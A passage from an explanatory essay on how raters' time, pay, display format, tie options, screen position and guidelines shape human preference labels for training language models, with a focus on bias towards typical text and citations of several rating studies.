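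P(better-liked option wins) = 1 / [1 + exp(−2vb)]

average decision time = (b/v) × tanh(vb)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The first line is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with 2vb as the difference in scores. That difference therefore depends on the texts, through v, and on the rater's patience, through b.

Here are some invented cases, in which the usual threshold gives a decision time of about ten seconds on a close pair:

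| Pair | Threshold | Better-liked option wins | Two raters agree | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear difference | Usual | 88% | 79% | 7.6 s |
| Slight difference | Usual | 55% | 50.5% | 10.0 s |
| Slight difference | Doubled | 60% | 52% | 39.5 s |

Suppose a dataset mixes clear and close pairs, all judged with the usual threshold. Across the dataset, slower judgments will go with less agreement, as de Langis and colleagues found. Yet the last row shows that the same raters would agree slightly more often on the close pairs if they took more time over them.

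The gain in the last row is tiny given that the time nearly quadrupled. When two jokes are almost equally good, extra time doesn't help raters much in deciding which is better.

### A head start or a steady pull

The same model shows how the two predictions about typical text could each be right. In the coffee joke example, the jokes are equal in quality, but the police report joke wins 59% of the time because it is familiar.

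Familiarity might give the police report a head start, so that the tally begins slightly in its favour and then moves only at random. If a rater doubles the threshold for deciding, the fixed head start counts for half as much, and the police report's share of choices falls to 54%. This is close to the idea that hurried raters rely on how easy a text is to process.

Familiarity might instead bias the tally throughout the judgment. Each time the rater looks again, the stock joke seems a little safer and the other a little odder. Doubling the threshold then doubles the difference in scores, and the police report's share rises to 67%. A patient rater would show a higher α than a hasty one with the same taste.

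It's hard to tell from ordinary records of response time whether the stock joke has a head start or whether some raters strongly prefer it and pick it without hesitation. Either would make choices of the police report quicker than choices of the gap year joke. To separate the two explanations, the developer has to randomly give some raters a short deadline and others a long one.

A method from research on reasoning would collect two judgments from each rater. People first answer as quickly as possible, under a deadline and with a distracting task meant to keep them from deliberating. They then take as long as they want to give a final answer. If raters judged pairs of equal quality this way and chose the typical text less often in their final answers than in their first, that would suggest that familiarity had initially favored it. Because people like to be consistent, raters might stick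 with a first choice they would not have made with more time. A separate group that answers only once, without a deadline, would show how much this affects the final answers.

### Does a quick choice mean a strong preference?

Response times might indicate how strongly the rater preferred the winner, which most preference labels don't record. The model above predicts quicker decisions when v is large, so a developer could in principle treat a quick choice as a strong preference and give it more weight in training.

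The signal is weak, however. In the invented example, the difference in judgment time between a pair that splits raters 88 to 12 and one that splits them 55 to 45 is less than two and a half seconds. Slow readers, long texts and interruptions could easily hide it. At the least, the developer would have to compare each rater's times with that rater's own average and adjust for text length.

Giving extra weight to fast choices could also make typicality bias worse. If raters are quicker to favour familiar text, some of their fastest choices will come from recognising a stock answer. The reward model would then learn most from the choices in which familiarity played the largest part. A developer who wants to use response times should first check, on pairs of equal quality, whether fast choices favour typical text more than slow ones do.

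### Reading and deciding

Time per judgment includes both reading and deciding. A rater comparing two short jokes reads them in a few seconds and spends the rest of the time deciding, while a rater comparing two long reports may spend nearly all of it reading. A 30-second limit would leave plenty of time to think about the jokes. But the answers de Langis and colleagues used averaged 272 words per pair, and at the speeds they recorded, a rater would get through about a third of that in 30 seconds.

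The raters skipped text even without a time limit. They rarely skipped words near the beginning of an answer but skipped more and more towards the end, especially in the answer they rejected. On average they skipped about 22 words of the rejected answer and 16 of the chosen one. Many seem to have formed a view partway through and seen no need to finish.

Reading only part of an answer could put original writing at a disadvantage when its originality comes late. A story with an ordinary opening and a surprising last paragraph will look ordinary to someone who stops halfway. An odd opening may put the rater off before the story explains it. The researchers did not find that raters disagreed more when they read less of the answers, but that doesn't rule out a shared bias, since three raters who all miss the same ending can still agree.

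Unusual wording also tends to take longer to read. One rater compared two answers about flavourings for beef patties. The first suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The second digressed into the uses of mayonnaise and claimed that "it's used as a weapon". Mouse tracking showed that the rater spent a long time on that phrase before choosing the answer that contained it, but not whether the rater was amused, puzzled or rereading to make sure.

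The same deadline for every pair therefore hurts atypical text more than typical text of the same length, because a rater who runs out of time will have understood less of it. An experiment on deadlines should start the clock only after raters have finished reading both texts. Otherwise, a higher α under time pressure might only mean that raters had not finished reading.

### Pay, minimum times and reading order

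Developers influence time mostly through pay and rules. A rater on a fixed fee per pair doubles their hourly earnings by working twice as fast. De Langis and colleagues paid $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, and some people who tried an early version of the interface complained that the mouse tracking slowed them down. The researchers advise anyone who adopts it to adjust the pay. Pay also needs adjusting when a guideline adds a step, such as writing down the idea behind each joke, because otherwise raters have a reason to do the step badly.

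Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, set out unusually detailed rules for slow judgments. Sixteen experts, each with at least a master's degree, compared long research reports written by AI systems. At least three of them judged each pair, in a fixed order of steps:

1. Read the query and note what it asks for.
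2. Read one report in full and then the other, without comparing them.
3. Reread them side by side and compare them on four criteria: how well they fit the request, usefulness, completeness and coherence.
4. Choose one and write down the main reason.

The researchers wanted to stop raters from deciding after skimming the first few paragraphs, much the same habit that the mouse tracking recorded. They encouraged an average of 10 to 15 minutes per pair and flagged any judgment that took less than three minutes so that the pair could be judged again. They paid per pair, at a rate above the local minimum wage for someone reading at the expected speed. Raters could not judge more than 30 pairs a day or work for more than four hours without a break.

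Every rater worked under these rules, so we can't tell from the labels what effect the rules had. They may well have improved the labels, but they leave some room for haste. A rater who spends four minutes on a pair instead of twelve will pass the three-minute check and earn three times as much per hour. The daily cap limits the damage, because no one can earn more than the fee for 30 pairs a day, but rushing still lets a rater finish those pairs in two hours instead of six. The researchers also mixed in pairs with known answers and retrained anyone who got too many wrong, which should catch careless raters more reliably than a timer.

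The four criteria don't include originality. The full reading in the second step should help a report whose best idea comes late. But raters then compare the texts side by side for omissions, contradictions and departures from the request, and this kind of analysis seemed to favour safe ideas in the train experiments. Fifteen minutes of it could leave α higher than three minutes of ordinary reading would. A developer who copies the procedure for creative tasks would do well to add a question, before the search for faults, about what each text does that others don't.

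A rater can also meet a minimum time by leaving the page open, but it is harder to fake having read the text. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later part of each answer. An interface like theirs could also keep the choice buttons locked until the rater has uncovered most of both texts. Either method would be fairer to fast readers than a fixed wait, though neither can make a rater think about the text after finishing it.

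## Side-by-side display, single ratings and longer lists

So far the rater has always seen the two coffee jokes together. A developer could instead show one joke at a time and ask for a score (a single rating), or show ten and ask the rater to rank them. Both approaches are common. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) surveyed 45 papers on generated stories, puns and similar texts. Of these, 24 used five-point ratings and 23 had people rank two or more outputs.

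### What is hard to judge alone

People find some qualities hard to judge until they have something to compare them with. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one, but among students who saw only one, those who saw the smaller one offered more. This second difference was weak by itself (p = 0.1), but the change between the two conditions was highly significant.

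Hsee's explanation is that most students don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. People therefore rely on whatever is easy to evaluate when they judge one option alone, and give more weight to what is hard to evaluate when they compare options. A later review by Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) applies the same explanation to many studies.

Originality, like the number of entries and unlike the torn cover, is probably hard to judge without a comparison. A rater can tell whether a single joke makes sense, but has to know what other coffee jokes are like to tell whether it is original. Originality should therefore have little effect on single ratings, and the gap year joke should do better next to the police report joke than alone.

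Telling people the usual range of an attribute can also supply the missing knowledge. Hsee had 202 students value CD players that differed in capacity and in sound distortion, a figure few of them could interpret. Students who saw both players valued the one with less distortion more highly, but among students who saw only one, the player with more capacity received higher valuations. When Hsee added that most players on the market had distortion between 0.002% and 0.012%, students in both conditions valued the player with less distortion more highly.

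The cliché lists that Luo and colleagues gave their raters may work similarly, because they show raters what other models usually write. A developer who needs single ratings could use such a list to make originality easier to judge, although the list is a much rougher guide than a numerical range.

Single ratings may also disadvantage ambitious texts with visible flaws. Hsee (1998) found that people judged a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware more favourably than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones, but only when they judged the sets separately. By analogy, an original story with one clumsy paragraph could score lower than a polished stock story, because a rater notices the clumsiness at once but has no other story to compare the originality with.

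### How comparison could favour the familiar text

Comparing texts could also lead raters to give more weight to ease of reading. In Dechêne and colleagues' experiment with Japanese characters, familiar characters had an advantage only among new ones, which suggests that people respond to relative fluency, or how easy something is to take in compared with the things around it. The police report joke would then benefit from appearing next to the gap year joke, which takes a moment longer to understand.

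That experiment varied which characters people rated but didn't vary how many they saw at once. Raters who score one text at a time still read many texts in a session and can notice that one is easier than the last. So mixing typical and unusual texts may be enough to create the contrast, and a side-by-side display might only strengthen it.

The net effect is uncertain, as an invented example shows. Suppose text A scores 8 for familiarity and 3 for originality, while text B scores 5 and 7. A rater multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results.

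| Effect of comparison | Weight on familiarity | Weight on originality | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single ratings) | 0.5 | 0.2 | **4.6** | 3.9 |
| Originality counts for more | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | **6.0** |
| Familiarity counts for more | 0.8 | 0.2 | **7.0** | 5.4 |
| Both count for more | 0.8 | 0.5 | **7.9** | 7.5 |

A's lead is three times the familiarity weight minus four times the originality weight. Comparison therefore helps B whenever the originality weight grows by more than three quarters as much as the familiarity weight. In the last row both weights grow by 0.3, which reduces A's lead from 0.7 to 0.4, but A still wins.

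We can't infer how large these weights are for text from the experiments on dictionaries and characters. The HelpSteer estimate of α isn't enough either, because it comes from scores alone and there is no estimate from side-by-side choices between the same answers to compare it with.

### Stories with and without a human comparison

Karpinska and colleagues tested how display affected story ratings. They took 200 prompts from a Reddit forum for short fiction and used stories by the forum's users and by GPT-2, an early language model they had fine-tuned on the same forum. No story was longer than 150 words. Three crowdworkers scored each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, likability and relevance to the prompt.

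When each worker saw only one type of story, human and GPT-2 stories got similar average scores. When workers saw both types for the same prompt, they scored the human stories significantly higher. Karpinska and colleagues attribute the difference to better calibration, and Hsee's theory would predict it. Someone who has read only GPT-2 stories may not realise how much better a story for that prompt could be. The workers gave scores in both cases, so the difference is evidence that the display can change labels even when raters don't have to choose a winner.

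A side-by-side display also protects against differences between groups of raters, because the same rater scores both outputs and applies the same generous or harsh standard to each. The researchers ran one task on three days, with the same human stories but different workers. The average likability score was 3.37 on the first day, 3.73 on the second and 3.42 on the third. A developer who collects single ratings for two models in separate batches could mistake a shift like this for a difference between the models.

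The result is harder to interpret for typicality, because the human stories may have been less predictable than the GPT-2 stories but were also better, at least according to the English teachers who judged them for the same study. Comparison may simply have helped the workers see the difference in quality. Measuring α would have required pairs of equal quality. Current models also write far more coherent stories than GPT-2 did, so showing a human story beside one of theirs would reveal different faults, if any.

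A developer can also show a comparison text without asking raters to judge it. In an example task from *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022), a benchmark for evaluating generated stories, the rater reads a prompt, a human story and a second story, but scores only the second story. This gives everyone who rates a story the same point of reference, but the choice of reference could affect the scores. The gap year joke, for example, may seem ordinary next to a brilliant and unusual one. Using different references would at least avoid scoring a whole dataset against one text.

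### Lawyers comparing and scoring

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared two methods of judging legal documents. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, using instructions that asked for different degrees of depth, precision, completeness and so on. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers one at a time against a rubric (a detailed list of criteria with points for each) or chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs. The 51 lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task.

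| Measure | Rubric scores | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |
| Higher-quality answer came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |

A rank correlation of 1 means the judgments put the three levels in exactly the intended order. The pairwise figure is so high partly because it pools about 17 choices for each pair of quality levels in each task. If each choice is right about two times in three, the majority will usually be right. Pooling would also amplify a bias, so a slight preference for typical text in each judgment could produce a very consistent ranking.

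Some of the advantage of pairwise choices may have come from length, because the better answers also tended to be longer. To check, Yang and colleagues rewrote the lower-quality answers to reverse which answer in each pair was longer, then collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the advantage over chance was associated with length, assuming that being longer helps the better answer as much as being shorter hurts it. Without that share, the higher-quality answer would win about 56% of the time, close to the 54.2% for rubrics. But the correction covers only the pairwise choices, and a legal answer may be longer because it is more thorough.

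One problem with relying on comparison to bring out originality is that it can give more weight to any feature that is hard to judge alone, whether or not that feature matters. For example, a lawyer reading a single memo may not know how long it should be, but can easily tell which of two memos is longer. Sunstein (2018) notes in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* that the existing experiments don't establish whether either separate or side-by-side evaluation is reliable.

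JudgmentBench also changed two things at once. The lawyers who scored answers saw one at a time and used a rubric, while those who chose between answers saw two at a time and used their overall judgment. The rubrics may have been the weaker part of the scoring method. When Yang and colleagues compared answers of different quality on one criterion at a time, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Raters using a rubric can record only the differences its writers thought to list, just as raters using an error checklist can't distinguish between the coffee jokes. Another group that gave each answer one overall score, without a rubric, would have shown how much of the difference came from the display.

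The speed of the pairwise choices calls for similar caution because each answer appeared in two of the three pairs, so lawyers had less to read as they went along. Yang and colleagues add that the lawyers may have saved time by using shortcuts, such as picking the longer answer.

### Ties

In Chatbot Arena (an earlier name for LMArena), people judge answers to their own questions. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the interface at the start of that year. A user typed any prompt, saw answers from two anonymous models side by side and voted for the better one. The site revealed the models' names only after the vote. Users who couldn't decide could continue the conversation, or press "tie" or "both are bad".

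The site gave no grading rubric, because Chiang and colleagues thought it would be hard to get so many different people to apply one consistently. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users. It paired models of similar strength more often, since those comparisons are the most uncertain. This ranks models efficiently, but it probably also produces more close calls, where familiarity can decide the vote.

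A tie button could remove typicality bias from such close comparisons or make it worse. Suppose 100 raters have to choose between the two coffee jokes, and 59 choose the police report. Forty have a definite reason for their choice, and they split 20 to 20. The other 60 see no difference in quality and follow a vague sense of familiarity, splitting 39 to 21 for the police report. If the developer adds a tie button and exactly those 60 use it, the remaining votes split evenly, which removes the bias.

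But people who favour an unusual text may be less sure of their choice. If 20 of the gap year joke's supporters and 10 of the police report's supporters press the button, the police report leads 49 to 21, and its share of the votes rises from 59% to 70%. Counting each tie as half a vote for each joke would reduce this to 64%. A developer who discards ties won't know which of these cases applies.

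Raters who have no tie button may use another option in its place. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) offered an "I don't know" option in every version of their interface. People ranking summaries chose that option significantly more often when the interface didn't allow ties. If an interface has only one such button, the developer can't distinguish raters who find two texts equally good from raters who can't judge them. Chatbot Arena's two buttons instead distinguish a pair of acceptable answers from a pair of bad ones. This is useful because developers learn little about how raters choose between good jokes from a tie between two bad ones.

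### Left and right

Raters may also favour a position on the screen. To see how this could distort α, suppose its true value is 0.5 for the coffee jokes, where the police report is twice as probable as the gap year joke. Suppose also that raters pick the left-hand joke without thinking in one judgment out of ten.

| Position of the police report joke | Its share of choices | Estimated α |
|---|---|---|
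| Always left | 63% | 0.75 |
| Always right | 53% | 0.16 |
| Random | 58% | 0.45 |

Random placement keeps position from favouring either joke, but the careless choices still pull the result towards 50% and make α look slightly smaller than it is. A display that makes raters more careless may therefore appear to reduce typicality bias when it has only added noise. The developer could check for this by recording the position of each text.

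### Longer lists and groups

Ou and colleagues classify interfaces by how many items people see at once (one, two or more) and by whether people give ratings, preferences or a mixture of both. Preference interfaces also differ in whether they allow ties. A person might score one summary, choose between two, or rank several on a scale from "terrible" to "excellent", with ties allowed.

One study tested six interface designs with 360 people, who judged either news summaries or colour adjustments to photos. An optimiser used each response to choose which outputs to show next, and people could stop after a few rounds if they were satisfied. Ranking a list of summaries took longer per screen than choosing between two, but the time per summary did not differ significantly. Scoring summaries one at a time took longer per summary than scoring them in a list.

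People also reported more ties in ranked lists than in pairs. But a list of five texts contains ten pairs, each of which could be a tie, so the higher count doesn't necessarily mean that a list makes people more willing to call two texts equal.

Ou and colleagues recommend the mixed design, in which people place items on a scale and can put several in the same place. It would suit a developer who wants to know which of two jokes is better and by how much. But the researchers measured time, satisfaction and the quality of the results, not whether any design favoured typical text. Their study also dates from 2022 and used a small summarisation model of that period.

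*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a display for training simulated robots that lets raters compare whole groups of behaviours. One part of the screen shows all the robot's recorded behaviours in a circular chart, with similar ones on the same branch. The rater picks two groups from the chart, watches their videos in another part of the screen and chooses the group closer to the desired behaviour. Raters can also add, remove or move individual videos before choosing.

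In an evaluation with experts, this design produced 86.7% more preferences than ordinary pairs. In a separate simulation, the trained robots earned 69.34% higher returns (total task scores). But the extra preferences are less informative than the same number of separate judgments, because one choice between groups produces many labels at once.

That could be a problem for unusual text. If the chart put the gap year joke on the same branch as "Coffee is a Tuesday that forgot its trousers", a rater who preferred a group of ordinary puns would mark both down, even though only the coffee line fails as a joke. The rater could move the gap year joke out of the group, but would have to notice it first.

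Most experiments on joint and separate evaluation used only one or two options. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) reports that adding a third option changed the preference reversal between the two conditions, so a developer can't assume that an effect found with pairs will be the same in a longer list.

### Making repetition visible

A list can show raters how often a model repeats itself, which a single pair usually can't. Suppose a model uses the mugging pun in 40% of its coffee jokes and never repeats any other idea. Both jokes will use the pun in only 16% of random pairs. In another 48%, only one joke uses it, so the rater sees a decent pun once and can't tell that the model uses it often. The pun appears at least twice in 77% of lists of six random jokes and in 95% of lists of ten.

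However, a longer list makes a difference only if the label records the repetition that raters see. If raters judge each joke on its own merits, three copies of a decent pun will each get a decent score, just as they would if raters saw them separately.

If raters mark the pun down when they see it several times in a list, its average score will fall, because a common joke often appears alongside copies of itself. The reward model scores each joke without the list, but training on these ratings will still lower the score it gives the pun. This would work against α, since the model's most frequent jokes would lose the most reward. But the penalty depends on how common the pun was when the developer made the lists, so the old labels will still lower its reward after training has made it rare.

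A developer could instead ask raters to compare whole sets, for example by showing two groups of five jokes and asking which group offers the better selection. Raters could then prefer a varied group without having to mark down any particular joke. The reward model would also have to score groups, because the usual reward model scores each output independently.

Neither Ou and colleagues nor Kompatscher and colleagues tested this use of lists. Ou's participants ranked several summaries of the same article, but the researchers didn't measure whether participants noticed or penalised repetition. Kompatscher's experts judged videos of robots. Neither study shows whether raters would see a repeated joke as a fault or simply as several good answers.

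### The order of tasks

Raters can also compare a set of alternatives one pair at a time. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026), creative professionals judged images, videos, web pages and apps made by AI models. For each prompt, they saw all six possible pairs of four outputs, with left and right positions randomised, and chose the one they preferred in each pair. They then scored the outputs from 1 to 5 for how well they followed the prompt, usability and visual appeal, with each question on a separate screen.

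Raters have seen the full range of outputs by the last pair, which should make originality easier to judge than in the first. Unlike a single pair per prompt, several pairs also let the developer check for circular choices, in which a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

But each output appears in three pairs, so raters see it repeatedly, as people do in mere-exposure experiments. With text, this might help an unusual piece more than a typical one, because the typical one is easy to read the first time and gains less from rereading. Repetition could also hurt some pieces, such as jokes, which are rarely as funny the third time. An estimate of α from the first pair could therefore differ from one based on the sixth, and a developer could compare the two by randomising the order of the pairs.

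The scores in this benchmark are also not independent of the choices. The interface showed raters a ranking based on the pairs before scoring began, and some may have given scores that matched it. Studies that compare single ratings with side-by-side choices should keep the two methods apart. Hsee assigned different people to each display, as did Karpinska and colleagues. Yang and colleagues had the same lawyers use both methods but never on the same task, so a choice could not influence the score of the same answer. A lawyer could still carry a general standard from one task to the next.

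Hopkins and colleagues found that their raters agreed more about whether an output followed the prompt than about its visual appeal. The raters' comments suggest that appeal mostly decided close choices between outputs that were already usable and followed the prompt. If raters of text behave similarly, the display will matter most for pairs like the coffee jokes, where both answers are acceptable and raters can choose only by taste.

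## Whether instructed labels still count as preferences

Suppose a developer adopts the five-step guideline for coffee jokes, which tells raters to choose the more original of two equally funny jokes. The gap year joke starts to win, and the developer's estimate of α falls. The raters may like the police report joke as much as before and simply be following the guideline. The developer may therefore be wrong to report that they are less biased towards typical text.

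### The case against instructing raters

Developers collect preference labels because they can't write down everything people want from an answer. If the guidelines already state what people should want, raters who follow them only repeat the developer's opinion. The reward model then learns that opinion, and the tuned model's output reflects the taste of whoever wrote the guidelines. For example, users who would have laughed at the mugging pun instead get coffee described as an aimless young traveller.

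The developer also loses a way to find out that they were wrong about what people like. Without the instruction, the labels could have shown that people just like stock jokes about coffee. If raters have a list of stock jokes to avoid, their labels will favour unusual jokes whether or not anyone enjoys them. The estimate of α can't reveal the problem, because it comes from the same labels. If the police report joke's share of choices drops from 59% to 30%, the raters may have come to appreciate the gap year joke more, or they may have followed a rule they don't care about.

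An experiment on hate speech shows that guidelines can thoroughly replace raters' own views. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Question | Guidelines | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
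| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The 20 people with detailed guidelines were applying the same criteria, and it's unlikely that they all came to feel the same way about hateful posts. The people who had only a short definition disagreed about as much as those who gave their personal feelings, and there was no systematic difference in which posts the two groups disagreed on. Röttger and colleagues infer that raters with little instruction fall back on their own views.

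If the same is true of jokes, raters who are simply asked to consider originality would still judge mostly by their own taste, while raters given a definition with worked examples and a list of clichés would mostly follow those instead. The most effective guidelines would then be the most open to the objection. However, the experiment asked for a yes or no about one post at a time, and raters choosing between two jokes may rely more on taste, even under detailed rules.

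Röttger and colleagues think it is sometimes acceptable for instructions to displace raters' own views. They distinguish descriptive annotation, which surveys what raters believe, from prescriptive annotation, in which raters apply one belief set out in the guidelines. A researcher studying how people differ over hate speech needs the first kind, and a company enforcing a content policy needs the second. They object to datasets whose creators never chose between the two, because the labels neither capture an interpretable range of views nor reflect one view consistently.

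The choice also determines what disagreement means. If two raters disagree about the coffee jokes in a descriptive task, their tastes may differ or one of them may have made a mistake, and the developer can't easily tell which. In a prescriptive task, either a rater misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines need revision.

Another advantage of prescriptive guidelines is that people can read the rules and object to them, but only if the developer publishes them. In 2021, a whistleblower shared the 300 pages of content guidelines that Facebook's moderators worked from.

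### No question is neutral

Leaving originality out of the guidelines would not solve the problem, because omitting it also affects how much weight raters give it. Without a checklist, Hosking and colleagues' raters gave little weight to factual errors, which are easy to miss. Raters asked only which joke is better will probably give little weight to originality for the same reason. A developer who lists only accuracy, clarity and relevance is also deciding how much originality counts.

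Vague guidelines can also lead raters to apply different standards. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, discusses the instructions for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback, which told raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater can't tell from this whether to apply company policy, their own understanding of the words or the standards of their community. Coyne expects raters to choose differently, which would leave a "fragmented hodgepodge" of labels, and suggests this may partly explain why raters so often disagree. He doesn't test this, but it fits the low agreement in the hate speech experiment's short-definition group.

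However, an influence isn't acceptable just because every task influences raters. Raters asked "Which joke would you rather hear?" can pick either joke, whereas "Choose the one that isn't on the list" determines the answer. A developer who uses the second wording needs some other reason for it.

One such reason is that a preference between two jokes differs from a preference between two models. Someone might choose the police report joke over the gap year joke every time they see the pair, and still dislike a model that tells everyone the police report joke. Both preferences are real, but ordinary pairwise labels record only the first. An originality instruction is a crude way to account for the second. A defender of the instruction might add that probably few users want the same joke forever, but a developer who assumes this without asking users is again relying on their own taste.

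### Answers with no opinion behind them

The objection holds only if raters already have a preference for the instruction to override. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that they often don't. They build on survey research by Converse (1964), who found that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their own answers at another time, apparently because many had no opinion and answered anyway.

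Ghafouri and colleagues arrange labels by how much they reveal about what the rater values. A non-attitude, an answer with no opinion behind it, reveals nothing. A constructed preference, which the rater forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind, reveals something but may change in another context. A genuine preference stays much the same over time and under equivalent wordings, fits the rater's related attitudes, and predicts what they do. Answers that come from confusion, inattention or a faulty task belong to a separate category, measurement artifacts.

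To place a label on this range, they propose checking whether a rater

- gives the same answer to the same item later;
- gives the same answer when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't;
- makes the same choice when the two outputs swap places;
- takes a consistent position across different items that involve the same value.

The first check can't easily detect preferences as weak as the one between the coffee jokes. Suppose a rater leans 59 to 41 towards the police report and chooses afresh each time. The chance of making the same choice twice is 0.59² + 0.41², or about 52%, compared with 50% for a rater with no preference. Telling the two raters apart would take a great many repeated items. But training can amplify small, consistent leanings, so a developer shouldn't throw out every rater who scores near chance. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a steady tendency, such as choosing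 A in 75% of contexts, can be a weak preference worth training on.

The researchers looked for inconsistency in two public datasets. In PRISM, where people scored chatbot replies, one rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same reply to "Hello". The researchers found 44 cases in which a rater's scores for an identical exchange with the same model differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These figures don't describe ratings in general, because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases. They also relied on their own judgment to classify the cases, partly according to whether they thought anyone could have a preference about that sort of content.

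In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons.

Their most quoted result, also from PluriHarms, is that filtering out the more inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. These were ratings of harm, so we can't infer from them how many choices between jokes or stories would flip. The appendix gives the flips only as counts, from a simulation that drew five raters at a time. The verdict flipped for 17 prompts when the sample came from the more consistent raters and for 11 when it came from the less consistent ones.

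The measure of inconsistency behind this result is also open to question. It compares how much a rater's scores vary across different prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm, with how much random sets of that rater's scores vary, and doesn't use repeated ratings. Someone who separates mild prompts from severe ones within a theme could count as inconsistent, so filtering might remove some of the more discerning raters. According to the abstract, filtering also shifts average ratings by over 13 points, but that figure is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. Dropping one half would move the overall average by roughly half as much.

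Even with these reservations, the idea of constructed preferences weakens the compliance objection. Few raters have a settled view on the two coffee jokes. If they form one on the spot, a guideline that mentions originality gives them one more thing to consider, and their choice may be as sincere as the one they would have made without it.

But an instructed label isn't necessarily a genuine preference, and the consistency checks can't show that it is. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass them while measuring something the developer didn't intend. A rater who obediently applies a list of clichés would also pass, probably with a better score than someone who is genuinely undecided.

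### What the labels are for

Whether obedience is a fault depends on the job that raters are doing. Coyne describes three possibilities. Under extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. Under evidence, raters tell the designers something they don't already know, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Under authority, raters represent the public and have a right to decide. An originality instruction has a different standing in each case:

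| Rater's role | A suitable question | May the guidelines tell raters to favour originality? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which joke fits our style guide better? | Yes |
| Evidence about a fact | Which joke has the less common idea? | They may define originality, but the rater must find the answer |
| Evidence about preferences | Which joke would most users enjoy more? | No, because that would contaminate the evidence |
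| Authority | How much should the model favour unusual jokes? | No, because raters are there to decide this |

Under extension, a good rater follows the instructions. The OpenAI researchers who made InstructGPT acknowledged in 2022 that they were aligning the model "to our preferences", and Coyne notes that they selected raters partly for agreement with their own rankings. Anthropic's researchers described a different aim that year. They mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement, an approach Coyne classifies as evidence.

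Coyne recommends extension for matters of style, or a mixture of extension and evidence where raters know what customers like. He argues that no objective fact settles whether a model should sound excited or neutral, and that the company has a right to decide how its product sounds. This seems right for tone but is less convincing for originality, because a model that gives millions of people the same few stories affects more than its owner's image. Coyne also warns that extension risks elitism and paternalism.

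A developer who wants to know what users prefer can't learn it from raters who were told to favour originality. The developer can still ask raters which joke has the less common idea, which is close to a factual question, and ask other people which joke they enjoy. This fits Coyne's main recommendation to split labelling into separate dimensions, each with its own procedure. The developer still has to choose w, the weight on originality, when combining the answers.

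Coyne thinks a group of raters can have authority only if it is random or otherwise representative and the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. He also thinks the same raters can't both exercise authority and extend the designers' judgment, because choosing and correcting them for agreement with the designers destroys their independence. But a developer could have a representative panel decide how much originality should count and trained raters apply the decision. Coyne describes a similar arrangement, Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside body chooses principles and a language model applies them.

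Having a panel choose w, the weight on originality, would answer the complaint that the model reflects the designer's taste, provided the members understood what they were choosing. Someone who says that originality should "matter a lot" may not realise that setting w too high can reward text that is merely strange, so the panel would need to see samples from models with different weights.

Part of the compliance objection is about honesty. A developer may collect labels under a strict style guide and then tell the public that people preferred the model's writing. Coyne calls this kind of mismatch misattribution, and adds that it can make the raters appear responsible for the model's behaviour instead of the designers. A developer who says that raters applied the company's style guide avoids this charge, although users may still dislike the style.

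### Raters who know they are training a model

A label can differ from a private preference for reasons other than instructions. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, which leaves both with nothing if rejected. Some participants learned that their responses would train an AI to make proposals.

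In the experiments described in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, participants who were training an AI held out for fair splits more often, even when it cost them money and whether or not they could benefit from the trained AI. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, with payouts of between $1 and $6.

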